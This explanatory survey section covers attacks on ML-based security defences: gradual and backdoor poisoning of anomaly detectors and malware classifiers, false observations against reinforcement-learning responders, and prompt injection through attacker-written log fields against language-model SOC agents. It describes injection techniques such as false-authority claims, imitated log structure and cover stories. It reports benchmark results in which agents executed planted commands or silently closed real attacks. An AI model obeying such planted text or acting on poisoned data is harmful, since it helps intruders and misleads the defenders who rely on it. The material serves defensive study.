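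ANTIDOTE replaces the mean and standard deviation, which a few extreme values can distort, with the median and the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). Suppose five uploads measure 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 MB, and an attacker adds one of 500 MB. The mean rises from 100 to 167 MB, but the median rises only from 100 to 102.5 MB. The standard deviation rises from about 8 to 163 MB, while the median absolute deviation rises from 5 to 7.5 MB.

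The system applies this idea in three places:

1. It centres the traffic data on a form of median that works for many links at once.
2. It looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation instead of the largest variance.
3. It sets the alarm threshold from a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values than a bell curve does, and fits that distribution using medians as well.

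Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE rejected more of the contaminated data than the original detector, protected nearly all routes, and had similar error rates when there was no poisoning. This is good evidence that switching to a better statistic can stop an attack that exploits a poor one. It is weaker evidence that ANTIDOTE would stop attackers who know it is in use, because the chaff strategies all aimed to inflate variance, the weakness of ordinary PCA.

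Robust statistics help less against small steps than against extreme values. Suppose the upload detector used the median of its accepted uploads as its centre, and the attacker supplied 10% of them, all above the median. The median would then sit above 55.6% of the legitimate uploads. If those uploads are spread evenly over the accepted range, the median shifts by 0.11r, the same as the average. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of r/3, it shifts by about 0.05r. Because the acceptance radius has already removed the extreme values, the median's advantage depends on how tightly the legitimate uploads cluster. If the attacker supplies more than half of the accepted uploads, the median offers no protection either.

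### Filtering, waiting and going back

Defenders can also test a new batch of data before adding it to the training set. They train one model with the batch and one without it, compare the two on a trusted set of labelled events, and discard the batch if it makes the model worse. Researchers call this "reject on negative impact".

The comparison needs some tolerance because even clean data can cause an extra mistake or two. Suppose the trusted set has 1,000 events and the defender accepts any weekly update that adds no more than two errors. If an attacker adds one error a week, the defender accepts every update, and after a year the model makes 52 more errors than it did at the start.

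A frozen reference model solves this problem. The defender keeps one approved model unchanged and compares each update with it as well as with last week's model. The gradual attack then fails in the third week, when the total reaches three errors. Concept drift will also make the current model differ from the reference, so someone has to investigate the difference and approve a new reference from time to time. An attacker who poisons the model slowly enough for the change to look like drift may get the poisoned model approved.

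The trusted set can also reveal only damage that affects the kinds of events it contains. If it has no large uploads from the finance department, testing on it won't show that the detector has started to accept them.

Waiting before training on new data gives defenders time to find out what it contains. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new events, for example for 24 hours, until there are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate confidently. If analysts learn on Thursday that an intruder has controlled an account since Monday, they can also delete the account's events before next week's training. A delay doesn't change the limit in the upload example, and it is useless against an intruder who remains undetected for longer than the delay. It also prolongs the wrong blocks at the new branch office.

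Rolling back to an earlier model is harder after gradual poisoning than after a bad software update, because there is no obvious moment when the model went wrong. In the upload example, a defender who discovers the attack on day 30 might restore the model from day 20, but that model's centre had already moved 83% of the final distance. The defender needs the copy from before the first junk upload, and must also remove the junk from the stored data, or the next retraining will bring the shift back. Any thresholds and exemption lists that changed in the meantime must also be restored to their state before the attack.

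The Airbus system combines several of these ideas. A neural network scores how unusual each event is, and other software links related events into a graph. If a graph looks suspicious enough, an analyst decides whether it shows an attack, a false alarm or something dangerous but authorised, such as an administrator's work. The system also stores past harmless events. It can replay them during training so that the model doesn't forget them too quickly, or use them to rebuild the model.

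The store is a sensible basis for recovery, but an attacker's events can get into it. It consists of false alarms that the team wants the model to learn from and randomly chosen events to which the model gave a low anomaly score. If frog-boiling has worked, the attacker's events also have low scores, so some will end up in the store, and a model rebuilt from it would learn them again. A safer store would keep events from before each model update separate and limit how many come from any one source.

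An attacker could also exploit the list of past false alarms. The system drops a new alert without showing it to anyone if it closely resembles one that an analyst has dismissed. An attacker could produce harmless activity that resembles the planned attack, wait for an analyst to dismiss the alert, and then carry out the attack. Defenders can reduce this risk by making dismissals expire and by limiting them to the machine and account that the analyst investigated.

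Dey and colleagues planned a test in which an automated attacker would gradually corrupt the model's picture of normal behaviour. But they hadn't finished the feedback part of the system, and their automated attacker could only scan networks for open ports. Their experiment showed that the system could pick out a staged intrusion from about two million events, but didn't measure its resistance to poisoning.

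### Backdoors in malware classifiers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that poisoning adds to a model. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. Gradual poisoning makes a detector more tolerant in general, which may show up in its error rate. A backdoor is less likely to show up there because it affects only inputs with the trigger, which nobody but the attacker is likely to use.

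Malware classifiers are convenient targets for data poisoning because their developers need huge numbers of sample files. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that malware for training often comes from web repositories and honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attacks. An attacker can therefore contribute files without access to the developer's database.

Suppose a simple classifier adds up points for suspicious features and blocks a file at a score of 3. An attacker writes 300 harmless programs, puts the same odd string of text in each, and uploads them to a repository that the classifier's developer uses for training data. The developer correctly labels them as harmless. Because the string appears in many harmless files and no malicious ones, training gives it a weight of −4. The attacker then adds the string to malware that scores 5. Its score drops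 to 1, and the classifier lets it through.

Checking the labels wouldn't help, since they are all correct. The trusted test set wouldn't help either, because none of its files contain the string. The video-game strings that got malware past Cylance worked much like a trigger, although no attacker had planted that weakness.

In their 2021 survey, Rosenberg and colleagues listed models with hidden triggers as a gap in security research because earlier work on them had dealt mainly with image recognition.

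A monotonic classifier can't learn this backdoor, because training can't give the string a negative weight, however many harmless files contain it. The attacker could still put suspicious features into harmless programs so that training gives those features less weight. That would make the classifier worse at recognising malware in general, so testing it on trusted data would be more likely to reveal the attack.

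With an ordinary classifier, the developer can train a second model without one supplier's files and compare the two. If adding a string that is common in those files makes known malware score much lower in the first model but not in the second, the string is probably a trigger. This method requires a record of who supplied each file, and it takes a lot of computation when there are many suppliers. It also fails if the attacker spreads the 300 programs over enough accounts. Ignoring strings that appear in only a few hundred files would stop the example attack too, but rare strings are often useful for recognising new malware.

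### Tampering with the finished model

An attacker with access to the defender's systems can change the model directly instead of poisoning its training data. In the toy detector that watches the payroll account, raising the threshold from 3 to 30 would let almost any intruder through. The attacker could also replace the model file with one that contains a backdoor, or add an account to the list of exemptions. Any of these changes takes effect at once, so the attacker doesn't need to send weeks of junk traffic.

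Digital signatures protect against changes of this kind. The process has four steps:

1. After training and testing, software computes a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes.
2. An approved person or service signs the hash with a private key.
3. Before loading the model, the detection system computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key.
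4. If the check fails, the system refuses the file and keeps using the last valid model.

The system has to check a model's signature before loading the model, because some common model formats can run code as they load. The signature should also cover the threshold, the exemptions and the code that computes the features, since changing any of these can help an attacker as much as changing the model.

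A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since somebody signed it with that key, but not that the training data were clean or that the key's owner signed it. If the developer in the backdoor example signs the classifier after training, the signature will be valid and the odd string will still get malware through. An attacker who has stolen the key can also produce a valid signature.

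A model from two years ago still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it to bring back a weakness that the defender has since fixed. The detection system therefore needs to check a current list of permitted versions as well as the signature. Defenders who want to roll back to an old version should have to add it to that list deliberately.

A record of data origins provides some of the information missing from the signature. For each model, it lists the hashes of the training files, who supplied them, when they arrived, who or what labelled them, and which code trained the model. If the developer later learns that one supplier was malicious, the record shows which models used that supplier's files and need retraining. But the record can't show whether a file is poisoned, because a poisoned file can have a complete and accurate history.

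Restricting access limits how much one stolen account can do. The service that runs the detector needs only read access to the model. The people who can add training data shouldn't also be able to sign the trained model, and the signing key shouldn't be on the machine that does the training. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over that machine can both poison a model and sign it.

Signing also conflicts with continuous learning. If a detector updates its parameters after every event, its current state never matches a signed file. Retraining in weekly batches avoids this because each batch produces one file that someone can test and sign. If a detector has to learn continuously, the defender can sign a snapshot every day and reload the last approved one when the live model moves too far from it.

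## Learned response policies and false observations

With reinforcement learning, a system can learn how to respond to an alert as well as how to score one. A program tries actions in a simulated network, receives points for the results, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. Such responders are still mostly a research subject. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of none in production that learned its responses this way.

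### How one false reading reverses a decision

The state of a network is its true condition, such as which machines an intruder controls. The responder usually sees only part of it, through an observation made up of alerts and sensor readings. It chooses an action and receives a reward, which is negative when something goes wrong. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward

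r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a responder can either isolate a payroll clerk's laptop or wait three hours for an analyst. Isolating it carries a penalty of 3 points for lost work, whether or not there is an intruder. An intruder left alone adds a penalty of 4 points an hour, which over three hours, discounted at γ = 0.9, totals 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84. One in ten laptops that reach this decision is compromised, and a sensor raises an alarm on 90% of compromised laptops and 5% of clean ones.

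| Reading | Chance of compromise | Expected loss from waiting | Loss from isolating | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 66.7% | 7.2 | 3 | Isolate |
| Quiet | 1.2% | 0.1 | 3 | Wait |

With enough training, the responder learns to isolate the laptop on an alarm and wait otherwise. If an intruder then silences the laptop's sensor, the responder receives a "quiet" reading and waits, losing 10.84 points instead of 3, even though its policy has not changed. A forged alarm makes the responder isolate a clean laptop.

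An attacker can also corrupt training with false rewards. If these heavily penalize isolation, the responder learns to wait even when it reads an alarm correctly. Or the attacker can behave in a way that training never included, without changing readings or rewards. An intruder whose methods set off the sensor only 10% of the time would get past this responder 90% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how realistic false readings are. According to *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), tampering with sensor data is generally easier than changing an agent's actions or parameters. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) calls direct tampering unrealistic in network defence, because cryptography can protect logs and databases. The greater concern, according to the paper, is an attacker who acts on compromised machines to bias what the defender observes. Cryptography protects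 a log entry only after a machine has written it, so an intruder who controls the machine also controls what it writes.

Misleading behaviour can be simple. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) describes a defender trained on a ten-machine network against a known method of stealing data. The defender's performance fell significantly when the attacker's only change was to include actions resembling those of ordinary users.

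### What training against false observations guarantees

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, a different group from the TIKI-TAKA researchers, gave the run-time attack a mathematical form. In their state-adversarial decision process, each step goes as follows:

1. The environment is in a true state s.
2. The adversary shows the agent a false state ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of permitted falsehoods.
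3. The agent chooses an action using its policy π(a | ν(s)).
4. The environment changes according to that action and the true state s.

For a fixed policy, a designer can in principle calculate how much harm the worst adversary would do. Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that a best policy may not exist, because doing better in one state may require doing worse in another. They also show that a policy that acts partly at random can outperform every predictable policy, since an adversary can make a predictable policy choose wrongly every time.

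They do prove a limit on the damage. The most that the adversary can take from the expected total reward is

α × D, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest possible reward or penalty)

D measures how much a permitted false observation can change the probabilities of the agent's actions, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 182. Total reward then lies between −10 and 10, so no adversary could reduce it by more than 20. The limit is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.11, and in the laptop example one false reading makes D equal to 1.

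The proof suggests penalising the policy during training for changing its actions when the observation changes within B(s). This worked well on some simulated robots. On one, Humanoid, the strongest attack reduced an ordinary agent's score from 5,271 to 884, but reduced the score of an agent trained with the penalty only from 6,624 to 6,074. On another, Hopper, the penalty raised the score under attack from 734 to 1,403, but the attack still reduced the agent's score by 60%.

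Simply attacking the agent during training, much as in adversarial training of classifiers, worked poorly. A Hopper agent that spent half its training under attack scored only 174 when it was not under attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the effects of an attack build up from step to step, so a strong attack can make the task impossible to learn, while a weak one does little for robustness.

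In the robot tests, the adversary could change each reading only slightly. Many readings in network defence are yes or no, so the smallest change is a complete reversal. If B(s) lets the attacker swap "alarm" and "quiet", the laptop responder can protect itself only by ignoring the sensor. Its best policy is then to always wait, which loses 1.08 points per decision on average. The original policy loses 0.51 when readings are accurate and 3.78 when the attacker reverses them in the worst way. The robust policy would therefore roughly double the responder's losses on days without an attack, and it would still protect only against the false readings that the designer included in B(s).

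### Early experiments with corrupted training

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) attacked the training of a network responder. In a software-defined network, a central controller can reconfigure the connections, so it is a convenient place for a responder. Their network had 32 machines and 48 links. The responder received 80 ones and zeros showing which machines were compromised and which links were on. It could isolate or reconnect a machine, move the critical server, or do nothing. Without an attack on training, responders trained with two learning methods both kept the server safe, and preserved 21 and 20 machines respectively.

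Reversing the sign of 5% of the rewards delayed learning, but the responder still found the best actions. Falsifying observations did far more damage. When the attacker could make one clean machine look compromised and one compromised machine look clean in each training experience, the average number of preserved machines fell to 3.3 and 4.9.

Over a whole training run, this attack requires the attacker to control many machines' reports. When Han and colleagues limited the attacker to two machines for each kind of false report, the responder did better but still preserved fewer than half of the machines on average. Attackers who used substitute models to plan their false reports did almost as much damage as those with access to the real model.

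As a defence, the researchers slightly increased positive rewards for actions that the responder had chosen deliberately. This made training much less vulnerable in a preliminary test, but the attacker in that test did not adapt to the defence. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a more principled defence against false rewards. This method considers every reward function that could plausibly be the true one and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

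### Unfamiliar attackers in the CAGE challenges

Most recent tests use CybORG, a network simulator, and the CAGE challenges built on it. In the fourth challenge, CAGE 4, a team of agents defends a company network for 500 steps against a scripted attacker. A perfect score is zero, and the team loses points when simulated users lose work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker completes a damaging action.

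*SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) uses MiniCAGE, a 13-machine version of an earlier challenge. One of its two attackers, B-line, goes straight for the critical server, while the other, Meander, tries to take over the whole network on the way.

In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to plan attacks against particular defenders in two simulators, CAGE 4 and CyberWheel. The model read summaries of earlier attacks and wrote a strategy, which a second model turned into code. The researchers then ran the code and used the results to train the first model further. Rice and colleagues instead adjusted the standard CAGE 4 attacker by hand, so that it took control of machines faster, returned to those it already held, and spent more of its time causing damage.

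| Defender | Score in usual conditions | Change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCAGE, trained against B-line | −19.0 | Meander attacks instead | −104.1 |
| MiniCAGE, trained to move first | −17.2 | Attacker moves first | −72.7 |
| CAGE 4, KEEP (graph network) | −187 | Attacker adjusted by hand | −1,116 |
| CAGE 4, H-MARL Expert | −136 | Attacker adjusted by hand | −843 |
| CAGE 4, H-MARL Expert | −133 | Trained language model plans attacks | −850 |
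| CyberWheel, standard learned defender | 4,575 | Trained language model plans attacks | 36 |

Masukawa and colleagues report that their attacker made the four CAGE 4 defenders they tested 628% worse on average. That percentage is hard to interpret because the same extra damage produces a larger percentage for a defender whose usual score is better. The results for H-MARL Expert also suggest that an attacker may not need a trained language model, since the manual adjustments did almost exactly as much harm.

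An attacker that spends more time causing damage would lower any defender's score, so weak policies don't explain all of the falls. But Rice and colleagues also tested a simple rule that was always given the true list of compromised machines. Their figures imply that it scored about −275 against the adjusted attacker, compared with −1,116 for KEEP. KEEP could therefore have avoided most of its loss if it had received the same information and acted on it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from poor observations and how much from poor decisions.

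All these tests change the attacker's behaviour or the order of moves, and none directly falsifies the defender's observations. Tests from 2025 and 2026 that do so are hard to find for CybORG and its successors. Han's team corrupted training, and Zhang's team worked with robots and video games, so neither team's results show how a trained network-defence policy would cope with false alerts.

### Protecting a learned policy

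Training against several opponents helps somewhat. A MiniCAGE defender trained against both attackers scored −40.2 against B-line and −79.2 against Meander. It did much better than a defender facing an attacker it had not trained against, but worse than one trained only against that attacker. Its worst score was no better than that of the defender trained only against Meander, which scored −79.0 against B-line.

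According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winner of the first CAGE challenge trained one policy for each of the two attackers, B-line and Meander, and a third policy to choose between them. An intruder who started out like B-line and then switched to Meander's methods might cause the third policy to choose wrongly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training an agent and training an adversary that learns to falsify the agent's observations.

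Memory can reduce the effect of a single false reading. McFadden and colleagues found that 40 of the 66 studies they reviewed did not fully account for the agent seeing only part of the state. They recommend including recent observations in the input or using a neural network with internal memory.

In the laptop example, isolating the machine is worthwhile when the chance of compromise is above about 28%. If the laptop's state hasn't changed and the sensor's errors are independent, two quiet readings followed by a forged alarm leave the chance at 2.2%, so a responder with memory waits. A second forged alarm raises it to 28.5%, just enough to justify isolation. But a real intrusion that began after the two quiet readings would produce the same readings, and the responder would lose time waiting for the second alarm.

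A second sensor helps if the attacker can't control it. Suppose a network switch also monitors the laptop and is as accurate as the laptop's own sensor. An intruder silences the laptop's sensor, but the switch still raises an alarm. If the responder treats the two readings as equally reliable, it calculates a 17% chance of compromise and waits. If it ignored the laptop's sensor, it would calculate a 67% chance and isolate the laptop. When the two disagree, the responder should therefore give more weight to the sensor that the suspected machine can't alter. The switch can still be wrong, because a forged source address can make it raise an alarm about the wrong laptop.

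When observations look unlike anything in training, the system can fall back to a fixed rule, but that rule can protect the network much less well than a learned defender. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) compared learned defenders with two simple rules on an extended version of the second CAGE challenge. On average, the attacker took between 2 and 99 damaging actions against the three learned defenders, 837 against a rule that restored machines, and 964 against one that only monitored them. The comparison used CybORG's B-line attacker, so it doesn't show how well the learned defenders would do in the unfamiliar situations a fallback is meant for.

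Rice and colleagues added a rule to KEEP that identified compromised machines from the true state and ordered them restored. The rule recovered about 67% of the extra loss caused by the adjusted attacker, but improved the score by only 12.5 points against the usual attacker. A real fallback rule would probably achieve less, because it wouldn't have access to the true state.

The rule also had to wait until an agent was free before giving it an order, because CAGE 4 silently discards orders to busy agents. When the rule didn't wait, only 60.5% of its orders to KEEP's agents took effect. A fallback on a real network also needs to check that each action has happened.

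An attacker may trigger the fallback on purpose by producing strange observations, especially if the fixed rule is easier to beat or does more harm to legitimate users. The attacker can also avoid triggering it by replaying normal readings, as in the water-plant experiments. The fixed rule therefore has to be acceptable even when an attacker chooses when it applies. This is easier to achieve if external limits already restrict what the responder can do.

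### From simulators to real networks

Researchers train these responders in simulators because the responders learn from mistakes that would be too harmful on a working network. Recorded data are a poor substitute for a simulator. *Prospective Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Active Cyber Defence* (Dhir, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2021) points out that real security data rarely show whether an attack took place, and can't show what would have happened if the defender had acted differently. The value of a trained responder therefore depends heavily on how well the simulator represents the real network, as *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) notes.

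Small details of a simulator can greatly affect a defender's losses. In MiniCAGE, the defender and the attacker take turns, which real intruders don't do, and changing who goes first made one defender's losses four times as large. In CAGE 4, the simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, including the orders it discards, and these deductions make up 41.4% of KEEP's usual loss.

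Chance also affects the scores. Rice and colleagues found that two runs of the same policy on the same 100 episodes could differ by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated the top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard. When they retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its published procedure, the average scores ranged from −317 to −190. The sixfold losses against the adjusted attacker are much too large to be due to chance, but a lead of a few points is very weak evidence that one policy is better than another.

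A poor result in a simulator is probably more informative than a good one. If a policy fails when a scripted attacker's behavior changes, there is little reason to trust it against people who, as Dhir and colleagues put it, have no obligation to follow any rules. A defender could run the policy on live alerts without letting it act, to see whether its choices look sensible, but this wouldn't show how an intruder would respond to them.

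## Language-model responders and instructions hidden in logs

Unlike a responder trained by reinforcement learning, a language-model agent reads free text, so an intruder can send it messages through text that the defender's own software logs.

### From a web request to the model's input

Suppose a company has a public login page for its payroll system and an agent that investigates alerts. An intruder types a sentence into the user-name box, claiming that the security team has approved this traffic as a test. The sentence reaches the agent in six steps:

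1. The intruder's browser sends the request. The sender chooses almost everything in it, including the page address, the attempted user name and the user agent, a short text with which a browser identifies itself.
2. The login page, or a firewall in front of it, rejects the request and writes a log entry. The entry quotes the sender's text, because investigators need to see exactly what arrived.
3. A collector copies the entry to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, the database in which a SOC gathers its logs. On the way, software may shorten long fields or change their format.
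4. An alert fires, or an analyst asks about failed logins, and software retrieves the matching entries.
5. The software joins the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved entries into one text, which becomes the model's context.
6. The model continues that text with a verdict, a summary or a tool call.

Blocking the request in step 2 protects the login page but not the agent, because the log entry for the block still contains the sentence. The intruder doesn't need an account or access to the network. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a single request can carry both an attack and text meant to excuse it. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) treats this as a new use of log poisoning, an older technique in which attackers plant hostile content in log files.

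The weak point is step 5. When a program queries a database, it can pass a user's text separately from the command, so the database never executes the text. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate data from instructions. An operator can label the log entries and tell the model to treat them only as data, but the labels and the warning are also text, and training only makes the model likely to follow them.

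After step 6, an agent may write its conclusion into a ticket or a memory file, and a second agent that reads it there can't easily tell that an outsider supplied the reasoning. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) call this evidence-chain contamination in *StateFence*. They also tested instructions split across several records, each of which looks ordinary by itself.

Some planted text never reaches the model, because step 3 cuts it off or step 4 retrieves other entries. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in August 2026, Seymour catalogued the attacker-written fields that reach a production SIEM and tested which of them can steer an agent. Many experiments give the text directly to the model, which makes the attack somewhat easier than in practice.

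### Which texts change a verdict

Pandey and Bhujang gave synthetic log entries to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Each condition had 200 entries, and 120 of them recorded attacks such as password guessing or an attempt to smuggle commands into a database. In every malicious entry, they added text to one field that an outsider could have written. They compared four classes of text:

- A direct override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
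- A persona hijack claims to come from someone with authority, such as a SOC administrator.
- Context manipulation imitates the structure around the log, for example by pretending that the entry has ended and a finished verdict follows.
- An obfuscated payload looks like encoded data.

The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response, with either no defence or one of three. Structured prompting puts tags around each field and warns the model that the contents are untrusted. Sanitising adds a keyword filter to structured prompting, while constrained output instead limits the answer to a few fixed choices. Four attack classes, four defence settings and three tasks make 48 conditions. The table gives the success rates of the two attack classes that worked well and the average over all four.

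| Task and planted text | No defence | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
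| *Average, all four classes* | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides never worked at classification and succeeded at most 15% of the time elsewhere. The obfuscated payloads always failed, but they were a weak test of encoding because they were readable text with a label that imitated an encoding. Their 0% success rate still serves as an accidental control, suggesting that the model hardly ever missed these attacks unaided and that the planted text therefore caused the successes in the table.

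The averages understate the risk because classes that rarely work make up half of each one. An attacker would choose the most effective text for each task. With those texts, average success falls from 68% without a defence to 30% with constrained output and 26% with sanitising. With 120 malicious entries per condition, the difference between the two defences is too small to rank them, but both rates are well above 12%.

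Constrained output unexpectedly made false claims of authority more successful at classification. They succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 15% under structured prompting alone. With 120 malicious entries in each condition, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang explain that the constraint applies only to the answer, so the model has already processed the claim and given it weight. When the model then has to pick a label, the claim makes it choose "benign" more often.

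This explains why constrained output did worse than the keyword filter, which removes some of the claims before the model reads them. It doesn't explain as well why constrained output did worse than structured prompting, which lets the same claims through. The extra failures in that comparison must come from the forced choice, perhaps because a single label can't describe an entry as suspicious but apparently approved, as a free-form answer can. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Pandey and Bhujang's account is a little inconsistent, since they call the choice binary but list three permitted labels, including "suspicious".

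Summaries failed less visibly. When the hidden instructions used imitated structure and no defence was in place, 96% of summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nothing needed doing. Pandey and Bhujang report that none of these explicitly labelled the entry benign, so a monitor that looks for such labels would miss nearly all of them. That count of zero is doubtful, because the one summary they quote calls the entry benign, but a summary can still mislead an analyst by omission.

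Summaries may not be the most vulnerable task in general. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares tested four newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B) with 64 poisoned cases per task, and found triage the weakest. Without a defence, the models assigned the wrong severity in 27% to 56% of poisoned cases, but failed on only 8% to 23% of summaries. Much of the triage failure was unrelated to the attack, because the models also got many of the clean versions wrong. Depending on the model, 19% to 25% of triage cases were right when clean and wrong when poisoned. The scoring also differs between the studies. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares required an exact severity label but passed any summary that covered half of the key points without relying on the planted instruction.

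Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program with fixed responses calibrated to earlier research, to see if it could replace the real model in tests. It predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of malicious entries from an undefended classifier, but the true figure was 0%. It was accurate for imitated structure in undefended summaries, where it predicted 95% and the true figure was 96%. Across all conditions, its average error was 22 to 30 percentage points, depending on the task, and its correlation with the real results was only 0.22 for classification, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations. Findings about one generation of models were a poor guide to the next, which is also a reason not to apply the GPT-4o mini percentages to a current product.

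### Cover stories and newer models

Few published tests cover models from the second half of 2026. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite as triage analysts in a simulated cloud company. The model received an alert, up to 25 of the underlying events, and an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. If it answered "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert.

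Even without planted text, the language model erased 31% to 44% of the attacks along with 90% of the false alarms it saw, leaving no alert about those attacks for an analyst to open. Canale found that fixed strings resembling instructions almost never made the model close an alert, while plausible cover stories in attacker-written fields led it to erase more attacks. A stricter rule, which let the model close only lower-risk alerts and only at a confidence of 0.9 or more, saved about a third of the erased attacks, but attackers who adapted their cover stories still got past it.

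An intruder can mislead a model with a cover story that contains no instructions. For example, an intruder copying payroll files might name the job after the year-end audit and add an invented ticket number. A model that ignored every instruction in its logs could still be misled by this, and so could a tired analyst. Realistic text steered OpenSec's agents more often than crude commands did. The remedy is to look up the ticket in a system that the intruder can't write to.

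The agent's own explanation is also a weak check on its verdict. In *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Wilson built a triage agent and altered one piece of evidence per trial. Changing one attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stayed coherent, so a wrong verdict could look well reasoned. Wilson recommends that defenders monitor silent closures first. An alert that the agent wrongly escalates at least gets a second look.

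All of these experiments mainly test whether planted text can hide an attack. Pandey and Bhujang, for example, did not alter the benign log entries, so their results can't show how often planted text would make a model flag a healthy machine as compromised.

### Agents that can run commands

A false verdict can delay a response, but an agent with tools can also carry out the attacker's instructions. In April 2026, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this risk in agents that debug cloud systems. These agents read logs, diagnose a problem and issue commands to fix it, much as SOC products do.

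The benchmark has 32 hostile texts and 10 harmless ones, stored among realistic entries in Amazon's cloud services. Each hostile text contains a command that would, for example, grant excessive permissions, copy data out or run the attacker's code. Some are blatant, while others present the command as a documented repair and cite the number of an invented company procedure. Shah ran eight models five times on each hostile text, or 160 runs per model. The test software intercepted every command before it could do harm.

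The hijack rate is the share of runs in which the agent's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one. The influence rate is the share of runs with any dangerous command, including one the agent devised itself. The last column of the table gives the hijack rate after Shah told the agents to report their findings and not to execute any fixes.

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Injection recognised | Dangerous command on harmless logs | Hijack rate when told not to act |
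|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% | 0% |

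Whether a model followed a planted instruction depended heavily on how it was disguised. GPT-4o did not follow one blatant instruction in any of five runs, but followed one that cited a procedure in all five. Devstral 2's output justified a planted command on the grounds that the logs documented the resolution. This mistake is understandable, because real incident reports contain repair instructions that engineers often should follow. Six of the eight models, all except the two Claude models, also issued commands that would have run an attacker's code.

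Agents sometimes ran a dangerous command even after recognising an injection. In the clearest case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a text as suspicious and removed the web address to which the command would have sent data, but then executed the rest, which changed a production setting. The planted address served as a decoy, and the agent acted as if removing it made the command safe.

Shah draws the same conclusion from the totals for the Claude models, but they support it less well. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the injection in 115 runs and issued a dangerous command in 31, but it did not recognise the injection in 45 runs, and all 31 dangerous runs could be among those. The same is possible for Opus 4.6, which issued a dangerous command in 25 runs and did not recognise the injection in 32. The totals do show that a high recognition rate does not guarantee that the system as a whole is safe.

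The influence rate also needs a baseline. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of hostile runs but 18% of runs on harmless logs, so the hostile rate alone is not evidence that the attacker influenced it. More than half of its dangerous hostile runs began with the exact planted command, however, and the attacker clearly caused those. Sonnet 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 19.4% of hostile runs and in none of the runs on harmless logs, though it never issued the planted command. An agent can still do damage if it investigates an attacker's false report with risky commands of its own.

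Telling the agents not to act was very effective for seven models, and it eliminated dangerous commands when the logs were harmless. Llama 3.3 still ran the planted command in 30% of runs, so an operator can't rely on the instruction without testing the model. The instruction also limits the agent to giving advice, and Shah's measure doesn't count cases where the agent recommends the attacker's repair and a person carries it out. An organisation can enforce the restriction more reliably by not giving the agent tools that can change anything.

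The hostile texts were fixed and written by hand. Sonnet 4.6 was not hijacked in any of the 160 runs. If the runs were independent, that would put its true hijack rate below about 2.3%, but they cover only 32 different texts, and an attacker needs to find only one other text that works.

### Why input filters missed the planted commands

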